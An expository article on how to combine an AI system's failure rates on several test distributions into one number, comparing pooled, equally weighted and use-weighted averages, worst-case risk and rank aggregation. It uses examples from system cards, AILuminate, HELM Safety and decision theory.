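# Summarising failure rates over several test distributions: averages, worst cases and expected shortfall

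## Test distributions, failure rates and the need for one number

Developers usually test an AI system on several collections of inputs before people rely on it. Each collection yields a failure rate, the share of its inputs on which the system does something it should not. Many decisions require a single number. A *summary rule* is a function that turns the list of failure rates into one number, such as their average or the largest rate. Banks and their regulators face a similar problem with financial losses, and they use rules that lie between these two, chiefly expected shortfall, which averages over a chosen share of the worst cases. Two summary rules can rank different systems first on the same test results, so reporting one number involves a choice about which failures matter most.

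### From inputs to a failure rate

An *input* is whatever the evaluator gives the system, such as a question, an image or a whole conversation with a simulated user. A *test distribution* is a probability distribution over inputs. The *failure rate* on a test distribution is the probability that the system fails on an input drawn from it. Evaluators cannot run the system on every possible input, so they draw a finite sample from the distribution, the *test set*, and use the share of failures on it to estimate the failure rate.

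NIST, the American standards institute, makes the same distinction under other names in its *New Report* (February 2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions were included in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

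It is generous to assume that tests experts write by hand represent real use. For one test in its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic used sixteen written scenarios about covert influence campaigns and had another model generate ten conversations from each. The 160 conversations are a fair sample of what those sixteen scenarios produce, but no sampling formula can show whether the scenarios resemble what real propagandists would ask for.

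A failure here is a yes-or-no event, so the failure rate depends on the rule for what counts as a failure. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a test of seven medical AI systems on 32 real patient cases, all seven systems picked the correct option on one multiple-choice case, but three of them had misread the image. The failure rate on that case is zero if only the chosen option counts and three in seven if the interpretation counts too. Anthropic grades strictly, and its graders marked down some answers that discouraged drug use because they also contained procedural detail. A failure rate is therefore incomplete without its grading rule. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines risk as depending jointly on the model, the performance metric and the distribution of inputs.

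### Why one system has many rates

The failure rate usually changes with the test distribution. The rates below, in per cent, are all for Claude Fable 5.1 and are 100 minus the success rates that Anthropic reports. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a product places before the conversation.

| Test | No system prompt | With the system prompt of the consumer product |
|---|---|---|
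| Harmful requests, single message, 16 policy areas in 7 languages | 5.33 | 0.47 |
| Child safety, single message | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Child safety, long conversation | 16 | 0 |
| Suicide and self-harm, single message | 0.70 | 0 |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversation | 40 | 6 |

On one topic, with no system prompt, the rate is under 1% when the user sends one message and 40% (±14 points) when the user keeps talking. The 5.33% in the top row summarises up to 112 narrower rates, one for each policy area in each language. It is about 1.7 points worse than the figure for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traces most of that gap to one policy area, illegal substances. A reader who saw only the overall figure would take this gap for a slight general decline.

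Developers also split their tests by who is asking and by how hard someone is trying to break the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for users under 18, requests that combine text and images, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads for a user). The model failed to resist 0.21% of the indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI reports elsewhere that the model failed to refuse 8.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks.

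These rates don't all support the same conclusions, because OpenAI made some of the test sets hard on purpose. It built one group around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". A list of failure rates may therefore mix distributions that imitate ordinary use with distributions built to find failures.

Failure rates can also be hard to compare across distributions. In its long-conversation tests, Anthropic grades each risk area against a separate rubric and advises readers not to compare scores across areas. Every summary rule requires that comparison, so an evaluator who uses one has to accept that a failure on one distribution counts as much as a failure on another, or correct for the difference in some other way.

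### Notation, and three models to compare

A system is tested on n distributions and has failure rates r_1, ..., r_n on them, each between 0 and 1. The *reference weights* w_1, ..., w_n are probabilities assigned to the distributions, so they sum to 1. They may represent each distribution's share of actual use, or someone's judgement of its importance. Often each weight is set to 1/n because there is no better basis for choosing them. A summary rule takes the failure rates, and the weights if it needs them, and returns one number.

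Machine-learning researchers already work with this set-up. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, start from data in several domains, call the list of a model's risks its "risk profile", and pass it through an aggregation function. Terminology is less settled elsewhere. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the HELM benchmark, uses "scenario" for a combination of task, domain and language, which is close to what "test distribution" means here. It has 16 core scenarios. In finance, a scenario is a probability measure used to evaluate a loss.

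The three models below are invented, and their failure rates, given in per cent, have no sampling error. We assume that a failure is equally serious wherever it occurs.

| Model | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Which model is safest?

No model has the lowest rate in every column, so the table alone doesn't settle which is best. Model A has a lower rate than B on D1 to D4 but a much higher one on D5. Model C has a lower rate than A on every distribution except D4. C also has a lower rate than B on D1 to D3, but a higher one on D4 and D5. Singh and colleagues state the general point in a lemma, which says that if a learner prefers one model to another only when its expected loss is no higher under every distribution still in contention, the resulting order is incomplete, meaning that some pairs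 stay unranked. Ranking those pairs requires an additional judgement about the distributions.

### Aggregating over inputs and aggregating over distributions

An evaluator first combines results on single inputs into a failure rate for each test distribution, then combines those rates into a summary across distributions. Authors use terms such as "tail risk" and "worst case" for both steps, so a reader has to check which step they mean.

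Within one distribution, a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. The failure rate r_i is then the mean of f(x) over inputs x drawn from distribution i. This mean doesn't show how failures are spread over the inputs. NIST gives an example from a reasoning benchmark, where a group of language models scored roughly 83% on average both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical validity. The models were more consistent when asked the same table question again than when asked the same logic question again, and more of the variation lay between questions for the tables than for logic.

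A system with a 17% failure rate could, at the extremes, always fail on 17% of inputs and never on the rest, or fail 17% of the time on every input. Averaged over the worst tenth of inputs, the failure probability is 100% for the first system and 17% for the second.

An evaluator could also look for the worst single input. For yes-or-no failures this measure is nearly useless, because a determined search almost always finds a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a panda for a gibbon. It argues that one such error does not show that the system is defective, and that only statistics over many test cases can. Judged by their worst single input, models A, B and C are equally bad, because each fails on some input.

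*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, also works at this lower level. It gives each prompt a graded risk score, then reports the mean over all prompts and the mean over the worst 5%. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) applies much the same idea one level up, to whole tests instead of prompts. For each broad dimension of trustworthiness, it averages a model's worst one, three or five sub-task scores, so that a good overall mean cannot hide a bad sub-task.

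*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability of a harmful output for one fixed query, which is f(x). OpenAI gives attackers a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 2%, at least one of fifty would succeed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). Real attackers adapt to the answers they get, so independence is a simplification, but a rate per attempt still can't be compared with a rate per fifty attempts without conversion.

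The notation settles the lower level: r_i is always the plain mean over inputs. What remains open is how to combine r_1, ..., r_n.

### What the number is for

To predict how many failures will occur in use, an operator needs tests that reflect important inputs in proportion to how often they occur, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* stresses. Model A's 30% failure rate on D5 adds 0.3 percentage points to its overall rate if D5 makes up 1% of use, and 15 points if it makes up half. The number of failures also depends on volume. The same paper suggests that one misclassification in 10,000 cases may well be satisfactory, which is reasonable for many products. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* discusses models that receive billions of queries a day, and at one billion queries that rate means 100,000 failures daily.

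A developer or regulator setting a release threshold wants assurance that a system's failure rate stays below some ceiling, including in conditions that are rare or that an attacker brings about. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that average performance is the wrong measure for this purpose, since a system with an excellent average can still have rare, severe failures. It points to nuclear regulators, who require redundancy and explicit analysis of uncertainty and do not judge a plant by its expected outcome. This is a strong argument against relying on the mean alone, but it leaves open how much weight the worst result should get. A ceiling on the worst result is also only as sensible as the list of tests behind it. If developers keep adding tests made from their models' past mistakes, the worst result may depend more on how diligent the test-makers were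 than on the danger to users.

People who rank models need only an order. HELM, as *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes it, ranks models by "mean win rate", the average over scenarios of how often a model beats the others. This is not a summary rule in the sense above, because adding another model to the table can change a model's mean win rate even when its own failure rates stay the same. That is harmless in a league table but would be odd in a release decision. Miller illustrates the ordinary difficulty with a fictional case in which one model leads another by 2.5 points on mathematics but trails it by 3.1 on coding and 2.7 on multilingual arithmetic. Counting wins favours the second model. Miller advises checking first whether the differences exceed the noise, and in his example only the lead on mathematics does.

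A single number is the least useful test output for an engineer who wants to find and fix weaknesses, because the engineer needs to know which distribution produced the high failure rate, and then which inputs. In *ClinEdge*, all seven systems failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in the clinical material than in any one system. A pass rate for each system would not show this. A summary can still help direct the search if it responds to high failure rates on individual distributions.

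The person who computes the number often isn't the one who acts on it. Singh and colleagues imagine an engineer who trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. A cautious doctor might want protection against the worst case, while one who knows the local patients well might prefer good average performance. They conclude that the doctor should make this choice when using the model. For test results, this is a good reason to publish the full list of failure rates with any summary, because readers can't recover the list from one number.

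### Why finance has candidate rules to offer

A bank regulator must also reduce many figures to one. A bank's holdings may lose a little in an ordinary year and a great deal in a crisis, and the regulator has to say how much capital the bank must hold. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe the risk of a financial position as the amount of money that one would have to add to make it acceptable.

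The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, bases the capital requirement for market risk on expected shortfall. *Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) describes the calculation. The bank estimates its average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes over ten trading days. It repeats the estimate for past periods of stress, using data that go back at least to 2007, and keeps the twelve-month period that gives the highest figure. It then recalculates that figure with no benefit from diversification across classes of risk, such as interest rates and share prices, and averages the two results. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange uses a simpler method to set the deposits it requires from traders, based on the largest loss over several hypothetical scenarios. Both procedures consist mainly of taking maxima and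 weighted sums, which evaluators of AI systems already do with failure rates.

Wang and Ziegel study risk measures that assign the same risk to any two losses with the same distribution under every scenario on a list. To apply these measures to failure rates, let each test distribution be a scenario Q_i, and let the loss X be 1 if the system fails on an input and 0 if it does not. The failure rate r_i is then the probability that X = 1 under Q_i. Because X can only be 0 or 1, r_i determines its whole distribution under Q_i. Any such risk measure, applied to yes-or-no failures, is therefore a function of r_1, ..., r_n, and so is a summary rule.

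Finance also has a theory of what such a rule should satisfy. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four desirable properties and calls the measures that have them coherent. The properties were meant for financial positions. A trader can add cash to a position, double it or merge it with another, but it is not obvious what any of these operations would mean for a failure rate, which cannot exceed 100%.

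## Averages: pooled, equally weighted and weighted by use

Averaging is the most familiar way to summarise failure rates. Its three common versions weight the test distributions differently and can give very different figures for the same model.

### Three averages of the same failure rates

To compute the *pooled average*, the evaluator combines all the test sets into one and divides the total number of failures by the total number of items. If test set i has m_i items, the result, ignoring sampling error, is (m_1 r_1 + ... + m_n r_n) / (m_1 + ... + m_n).

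The *equally weighted average* is (r_1 + ... + r_n) / n, however many items each set contains. The *use-weighted average* is w_1 r_1 + ... + w_n r_n, where w_i is the share of real requests that come from distribution i.

For the three invented models, the equally weighted averages are 7.6% for A, 8% for B and 7.2% for C. Suppose the test sets for D1 to D5 contain 4,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 200 items, and model A fails on 40, 10, 20, 40 and 60 of them. Its pooled average is then 170 failures in 7,200 items, or 2.4%, which is less than a third of its equally weighted average. Pooling lowers the weight of D5, where A does badly, from 20% to under 3%, and raises the weight of D1, where A almost never fails, from 20% to 56%. If the D1 and D5 test sets swapped sizes, the pooled average would be 17.7%.

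The last column below assumes that D1 to D5 make up 70, 10, 10, 9 and 1% of real use. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Equally weighted | Pooled | Weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| B | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Each average estimates the failure rate on a mixture of the five distributions. Equal weighting gives each distribution a fifth of the mixture. Pooling weights each one by the size of its test set, which often depends on how easy the items were to write. The use-weighted average weights each one by its share of real use, so it estimates the failure rate for the people who will use the system. Pooling gives the same answer if the evaluator drew the items at random from real traffic, because the set sizes are then proportional to use.

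### When the average is the expected loss

The main argument for averaging is that the use-weighted average determines expected loss. Suppose a share w_i of future requests will come from distribution i, where the failure rate is r_i, and every failure causes the same loss c. The probability that the next request fails is then the use-weighted average, w_1 r_1 + ... + w_n r_n, and the expected loss over N requests is N × c times that figure. This is true even if failures come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. The model with the lowest use-weighted average therefore has the lowest expected loss.

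The conclusion follows from the premises, though someone might care about more than the expected total, such as who suffers the failures. The premises are more often the problem.

Before release, developers can only guess the weights that match real use, and for harmful requests they may never learn them. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe a safety benchmark whose prompts come from paid suppliers. They say that recording real users' prompts would be almost impossible, given privacy rules and the nature of the requests. Equal weighting, the usual fallback, also assumes that each test set represents an equal share of use, so splitting or duplicating a test set changes the assumed pattern of use.

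An evaluator can at least work out how wrong the weights would have to be to change the decision. Suppose D5 makes up some share of use and D1 to D4 split the rest equally. Model A then has the lowest average if D5's share is below about 17%, C if it is between about 17% and 26%, and B if it is higher. Equal weighting puts D5 at 20%, so C would lose its first place in the table to A if that guess were more than about three points too high.

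**Changing use.** Weights that were right at release can go out of date. If D5 grows from 1% to 5% of use at the expense of D1, model A's average rises from 1.7% to 2.8% and C's from 1.8% to 2.5%, so C becomes the better choice. The developer can recalculate these averages without new tests, provided the five failure rates are still correct and only the mix has changed.

**Unequal harm.** If a failure on distribution i does harm c_i, the expected harm per request is w_1 c_1 r_1 + ... + w_n c_n r_n. Suppose a failure on D5 does ten times the harm of any other. With the original use weights, the expected harm from 100 requests to model A then equals that of 4.4 ordinary failures, and for model C it equals that of 3.4. Averaging can handle unequal harms once someone has assigned values to them, but agreeing on those values is difficult. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*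 (2024), which describes an earlier version of AILuminate, notes that a fixed pass mark would probably have to differ between hazards, because some, such as the creation of child abuse material, carry an extremely high risk of harm.

An average weighted by use is harder to correct when users choose their inputs to get harmful answers, because the weights then depend on the failure rates. These users try different approaches and keep using the ones that work. If one user in ten goes straight to the distribution where the model fails most, and the rest behave as before, Model A's failure rate in use rises from 1.7% to 4.5%. If everyone did this, the average would equal the worst-case risk.

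Attackers can also write new inputs that no test set contains. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, in which an automated search raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Attacks also affect some models more than others. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, compared nine models on a set of harmful requests with and without automated jailbreaks. On the plain requests, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.913 and GPT-4o mini 0.849, where 1 is the safest score. With jailbreaks, the order reversed: Haiku scored 0.625 and GPT-4o mini 0.765. If an evaluator averaged over both kinds of request, the ranking of these two models would therefore depend on the assumed share of attackers.

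### How published safety benchmarks form an overall figure

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit association MLCommons, tests chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical, such as violent crime, weapons of mass harm, and suicide and self-harm. Five are non-physical, such as defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings, so an organisation can leave them out if they don't apply to its product. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, and an ensemble of language models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules.

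The overall score is a pooled average, the number of violating responses divided by the total number of responses. Because every category has 1,000 prompts, it is also the equally weighted average of the 12 category rates. The equal category sizes avoid the distortion that moved model A from 7.6% to 2.4%. The score is not weighted by use or by harm, so a violation about electoral advice counts as much as one about nerve gas.

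MLCommons then turns the score into a grade by comparing it with a reference score, which is the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. A system is graded "Very Good" if its violation rate is at most half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that rate, "Fair" if it is up to 3 times, and "Poor" if it is higher. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, a violation rate of at most 0.1%. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, mostly models from 2024. Four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent.

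A relative grade helps a buyer compare products, but it does not give the expected loss. As the small open models improve, a system can drop a grade even if its own failure rate stays the same. The fixed threshold applies to an average, so it can hide failures concentrated in one category. On 12,000 prompts, 0.1% allows 12 violations, and all 12 could concern weapons of mass harm. The system would then fail 1.2% of the prompts in that category and still be graded Excellent overall. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a reader can find such a case by checking those grades.

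The 2024 proof of concept, version 0.5, used a worst-case rule instead. It graded each system on seven hazards and took the lowest grade as the overall grade, "to minimize the risk that we overstate the safety" of the systems. Five of the 13 systems received the worst overall grade, but only three of those had it on every hazard.

Pooling would have been a poor choice for that version, because 27,250 of its 43,090 prompts (63%) concerned hate. The designers had filled prompt templates with the names of many protected groups, so the number of hate prompts did not reflect how often people ask for hateful text. The paper's reference rates for the seven hazards give a pooled average of 1.2% and an equally weighted average of 1.1%. These are close only because the rate for hate, 1.3%, is near the average. If the prompt counts for hate and sex-related crimes had been swapped, the pooled average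 would have been 2.2%, because sex-related crimes had the highest rate (3.0%).

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five existing benchmarks and takes the plain mean of their scores. Their listed sizes run from 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests to 58,492 questions in BBQ, a test of social bias. If all the items had been pooled, the overall score would have mostly measured bias, with some older attack prompts also contributing. With equal weighting, each benchmark counts for 20% of the score, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts as much as 585 BBQ questions.

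The five benchmarks also count different things as mistakes. BBQ penalises wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, often ones that fit a stereotype. XSTest includes harmless requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and refusing them is the mistake. An unweighted mean gives these mistakes the same weight as helping with fraud. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that their results cannot show that a model is safe, because the benchmarks do not cover all risks. Broader coverage alone would not settle how many refusals to help with a computer process are as bad as one successful scam.

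### Better on average, worse for most cases

Even with the right weights, an average can also hide which groups the failures fall on. In an invented example, 77% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 23% to another. One diagnostic model is right for 78% of the larger group and 90% of the smaller, while a second is right for 80% and 70%. The first model has the higher average accuracy, 80.8% against 77.7%, but it is less accurate for the larger group, which makes up more than three quarters of the patients.

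A study from Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found evidence of a similar pattern in real data. When researchers train many models on data from one setting and test them in another, the models that do best in the old setting usually do best in the new one too. The group suspected that this holds for the new data as a whole but fails in large parts of it.

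They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings. They recorded each model's accuracy in the old setting and which examples it got right in the new one. They then searched for a subset of the new examples, of a given size, on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with accuracy in the old setting. To guard against chance findings, they ran the search on some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

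The clearest case was chest X-rays. Across all 71,433 images from the new source, the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images it was −0.60, so models that did better in the old setting tended to do worse on 77% of the new images. In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 covered about 6% of a set of sketches, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and half of a set of online comments. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and there was almost no correlation on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations.

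MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university news item, quotes Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This claim goes further than the paper's measurements. A negative correlation across 1,800 models means that better models tend to do worse on the subset, but the best model need not come last. The researchers also searched deliberately for the subset, which does not correspond neatly to a group of patients that a doctor would recognise. A category of lung-lining disease that they single out appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. For vision-language models with no training on the task, the correlations on the selected subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers decline to call those models robust, since their earlier training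 may have included the public datasets.

The expected-loss argument still holds. If the hospital's patients resemble the full set, the model with the best average makes the fewest errors there. But a clinic whose patients resemble the subset would choose badly if it relied on that average. A different summary rule would not help the clinic either, because nobody had listed the subset as a test distribution before the search found it.

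### Combining ranks instead of rates

Averages require a common scale, but *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that scores on different tests may not share one, since tests differ in scaling and difficulty. An evaluator who doubts that a point on D1 is worth the same as a point on D5 can rank the models on each distribution and ignore the sizes of the differences. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates.

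Majority voting across distributions can fail to pick a winner, as it does for the three invented models when only D3, D4 and D5 are counted. A has a lower failure rate than B on D3 and D4, B has a lower rate than C on D4 and D5, and C has a lower rate than A on D3 and D5. Each model therefore beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in elections in 1785.

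In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that changing the voting method cannot remove every such difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, a method should satisfy five conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every voter prefers x to y, so does the result.
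- No single voter's strict preferences always prevail.
- The order of x and y in the result depends only on how voters rank x against y (the independence condition).

With at least two voters and three candidates, no method satisfies all five. Arrow let voters submit only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's strength of preference to another's. His theorem does not apply to averages of failure rates, because they use the sizes of the differences. Averages always give a consistent order, and the comparison of two models depends only on those two models' rates. Averaging assumes that a unit means the same thing everywhere, which Arrow refused to assume for people. The assumption is more plausible for failure rates, because they are all probabilities of the same kind of event, and the evaluator can correct for unequal harm by explicitly weighting failures by their harm.

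Rank aggregation can still work when the rankings have some structure. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, identify three patterns, each of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking (the first two need an odd number of voters):

- **Single-peaked:** the models can stand in a line, for instance by size, so that every voter has one favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it in either direction.
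- **Group-separable:** within any set of three or more models, there is a group that every voter places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Near-consensus:** any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

They looked for these patterns in results for language models on 57 exam subjects. The voters were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, applied to one subject at a time. At least one pattern held on all 57 subjects in 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, the single-peaked pattern by itself held on all the subjects in 99% of cases. When only one of three measures was a version of accuracy, majority voting still gave a consistent ranking about 81% of the time.

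The patterns are sufficient for a consistent majority ranking, but not necessary. Across all five distributions, models A, B and C fit none of the three patterns, yet majority voting still ranks them C, A, B. If the vote produces a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, they recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing within that group based on the needs of the application.

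Many leaderboards avoid circles by averaging ranks, or by using HELM's mean win rate, which gives the same order. Both methods violate the independence condition. On the five distributions, C has an average rank of 1.6 and A has 2.0. Suppose the developer of B releases three near-copies of it, which rank between A and C only on D4. A's average rank becomes 2.6 and C's becomes 2.8, so A overtakes C. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model caused real reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. Across 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the overall ranking was more sensitive to trivial changes when the tests disagreed more about the order of the models.

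In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, the economist Eric Maskin (2024) argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that suitably modifying it removes the impossibility. Relaxing the condition makes sense in an election, because a voter who ranks many candidates between x and y probably strongly prefers one of those two to the other. An evaluator with failure rates does not need this indirect evidence, because the rates already show how far apart the models are.

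Ranks may still be the best option when scores are not comparable, but they discard the level of risk. If model A failed on every input from D5 instead of 30% of them, its rank on every distribution would stay the same, while its equally weighted average would rise from 7.6% to 21.6%.

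## Worst-case risk and regret

An evaluator who does not trust any set of weights can instead report the largest failure rate, called the *worst-case risk*, max(r_1, ..., r_n). It is 30% for model A, 8% for B and 18% for C. Model B is the safest on this measure, although it did worst on all three averages.

Worst-case risk depends only on the highest failure rate in the list. If model A failed on 29% of inputs from each of D1 to D4, instead of 1% to 4%, its worst-case risk would still be 30%.

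### What the largest rate guarantees

Suppose real inputs come from a mixture of the listed distributions, in unknown shares q_1, ..., q_n. The failure rate on that mixture is q_1 r_1 + ... + q_n r_n. This is a weighted average of the r_i, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and it equals the largest when all inputs come from the worst distribution. The worst-case risk is therefore the highest failure rate over all mixtures.

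The developer of model B can therefore promise a failure rate of at most 8% for any mix of D1 to D5, even if the mix changes from day to day. The developer couldn't base this promise on an average, because averages change with the mix.

The promise holds only if each distribution stays as it was during testing. Suppose D5 consists of questions about medicines, and users begin to ask mostly about doses for infants. The failure rate on D5 may then rise above the measured figure. An evaluator could check for this by splitting D5 into narrower test distributions, which cannot lower the worst-case risk. The promise also does not cover distributions that nobody listed. Singh and colleagues describe a line of research on learning from several domains that assumes the inputs in use will come from a mixture of the known domains.

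Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, try to cover unlisted distributions too. They fix a domain of possible inputs and take the worst failure rate over every distribution whose entropy is within γ of the maximum. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads across the domain, and is highest for the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution over half of the domain, for example, has an entropy log 2, or about 0.69, below the maximum. If a system fails on 1% of inputs drawn uniformly from the whole domain, the simpler form of their bound limits its failure rate to about 30% on every distribution with entropy within 0.69 of the maximum. This guarantee is weak, and it requires a uniform sample of the domain, which is hard to define for all possible conversations.

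### Choosing without a single set of weights

Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) compares decision rules by their risk, meaning their expected loss, under each probability distribution that might be the true one. If the experimenter knows how probable each distribution is, the best rule is the one with the lowest average risk. Wald thought that experimenters seldom know this, because in many problems they cannot assume that such probabilities exist, and where the probabilities do exist, they are usually unknown. For those cases he considered it generally reasonable to choose the *minimax* rule, the one whose largest risk is smallest. When the same approach is used to compare models across test distributions, the minimax choice is the model with the lowest worst-case risk.

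Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax choice has the lowest average risk for some set of weights, which he called "least favorable". For model B, one such set gives D5 a weight of 30% and the other four distributions 17.5% each. The averages are then 10.4% for A, 8% for B and about 8.6% for C, so someone who believes in weights like these would pick B, as would someone comparing worst cases.

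Wald interpreted the decision problem as a zero-sum game between two players. This fits an attacker, who looks for the distribution on which the system fails most. It fits ordinary users less well, since they aren't trying to make the system fail.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the colour of a drawn ball don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because if the chance of black were below one half, the chance of red would be above it. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a set of probabilities and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over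 the set, a rule called *maxmin expected utility*. For failure rates, this means judging each model by its highest average failure rate over a set of plausible weights.

They prove that a person's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when they follow this rule for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probabilities. Three of the axioms are common in decision theory: the preferences form a consistent order, have no sudden jumps, and favour an option that does at least as well in every state of the world. The other two give the rule its character:

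- **Certainty independence:** mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two options are equally good, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either.

The second of these allows hedging. Suppose one model fails on 16% of inputs from D1 and none from D2, while another does the reverse. A product that sends each request to one of them at random fails on 8% of inputs from each distribution. The worst-case risk falls from 16% to 8%, while the equally weighted average stays at 8%. Under standard expected utility theory, someone who is indifferent between the two models cannot strictly prefer the mixture, but that preference seems sensible for someone who doesn't know which distribution will dominate.

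### When something is known about the weights

The theorem does not determine which weights belong in the set. Worst-case risk comes from the largest possible set, which contains every way of dividing use among the distributions, including obviously absurd mixes. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that Wald's criterion was "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts the complaint and adds that, under this criterion, the choice of a medical treatment can be the same whatever the results of a trial.

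An operator who has some information about use can use a smaller set. Suppose the operator knows from the logs of similar products that D5 will never exceed 5% of use, and knows nothing else. Model A's highest possible average is then 5.3%, when 5% of use falls on D5 and the rest on D4. The highest possible average is 8% for B and 18% for C, so the limit on D5 moves A from last place to first.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two kinds of reason for such a choice. Preferring one option to another is "objectively rational" if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the other's lowest. Model A beats B under every mix in which D5 is at most 5%, so preferring A to B requires no pessimism. Preferring A to C does require pessimism, because C has the lower average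 failure rate if all use falls on D1 to D3.

Savage's complaint is therefore a good reason to exclude weights that the evidence rules out, but not to return to a single average. That evidence has to be sound, though. If D5's share could rise above about 15%, model A would lose its lead over B, and attackers who discovered D5 could easily push it that high.

### One very hard test set

Worst-case risk has another weakness, which remains even if the evaluator knows how the models will be used. Suppose the evaluator adds a sixth test distribution, D6, in which the answer key is wrong for 40% of the questions. Even a perfect system would fail on 40% of D6. If models A, B and C all fail at that rate, all three have a worst-case risk of 40%, and the summary no longer shows the large differences between them on D1 to D5.

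The table below gives failure rates in per cent. Adding D6 reverses the order of the three models, even though their rates on D6 are within two points of one another.

| Model | Worst-case risk on D1 to D5 | Failure rate on D6 | Worst-case risk on D1 to D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| C | 18 | 41 | 41 |

Statisticians face the same problem when choosing between treatments. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) notes that all available rules can be equally good under Wald's criterion, which then gives no basis for choosing between them.

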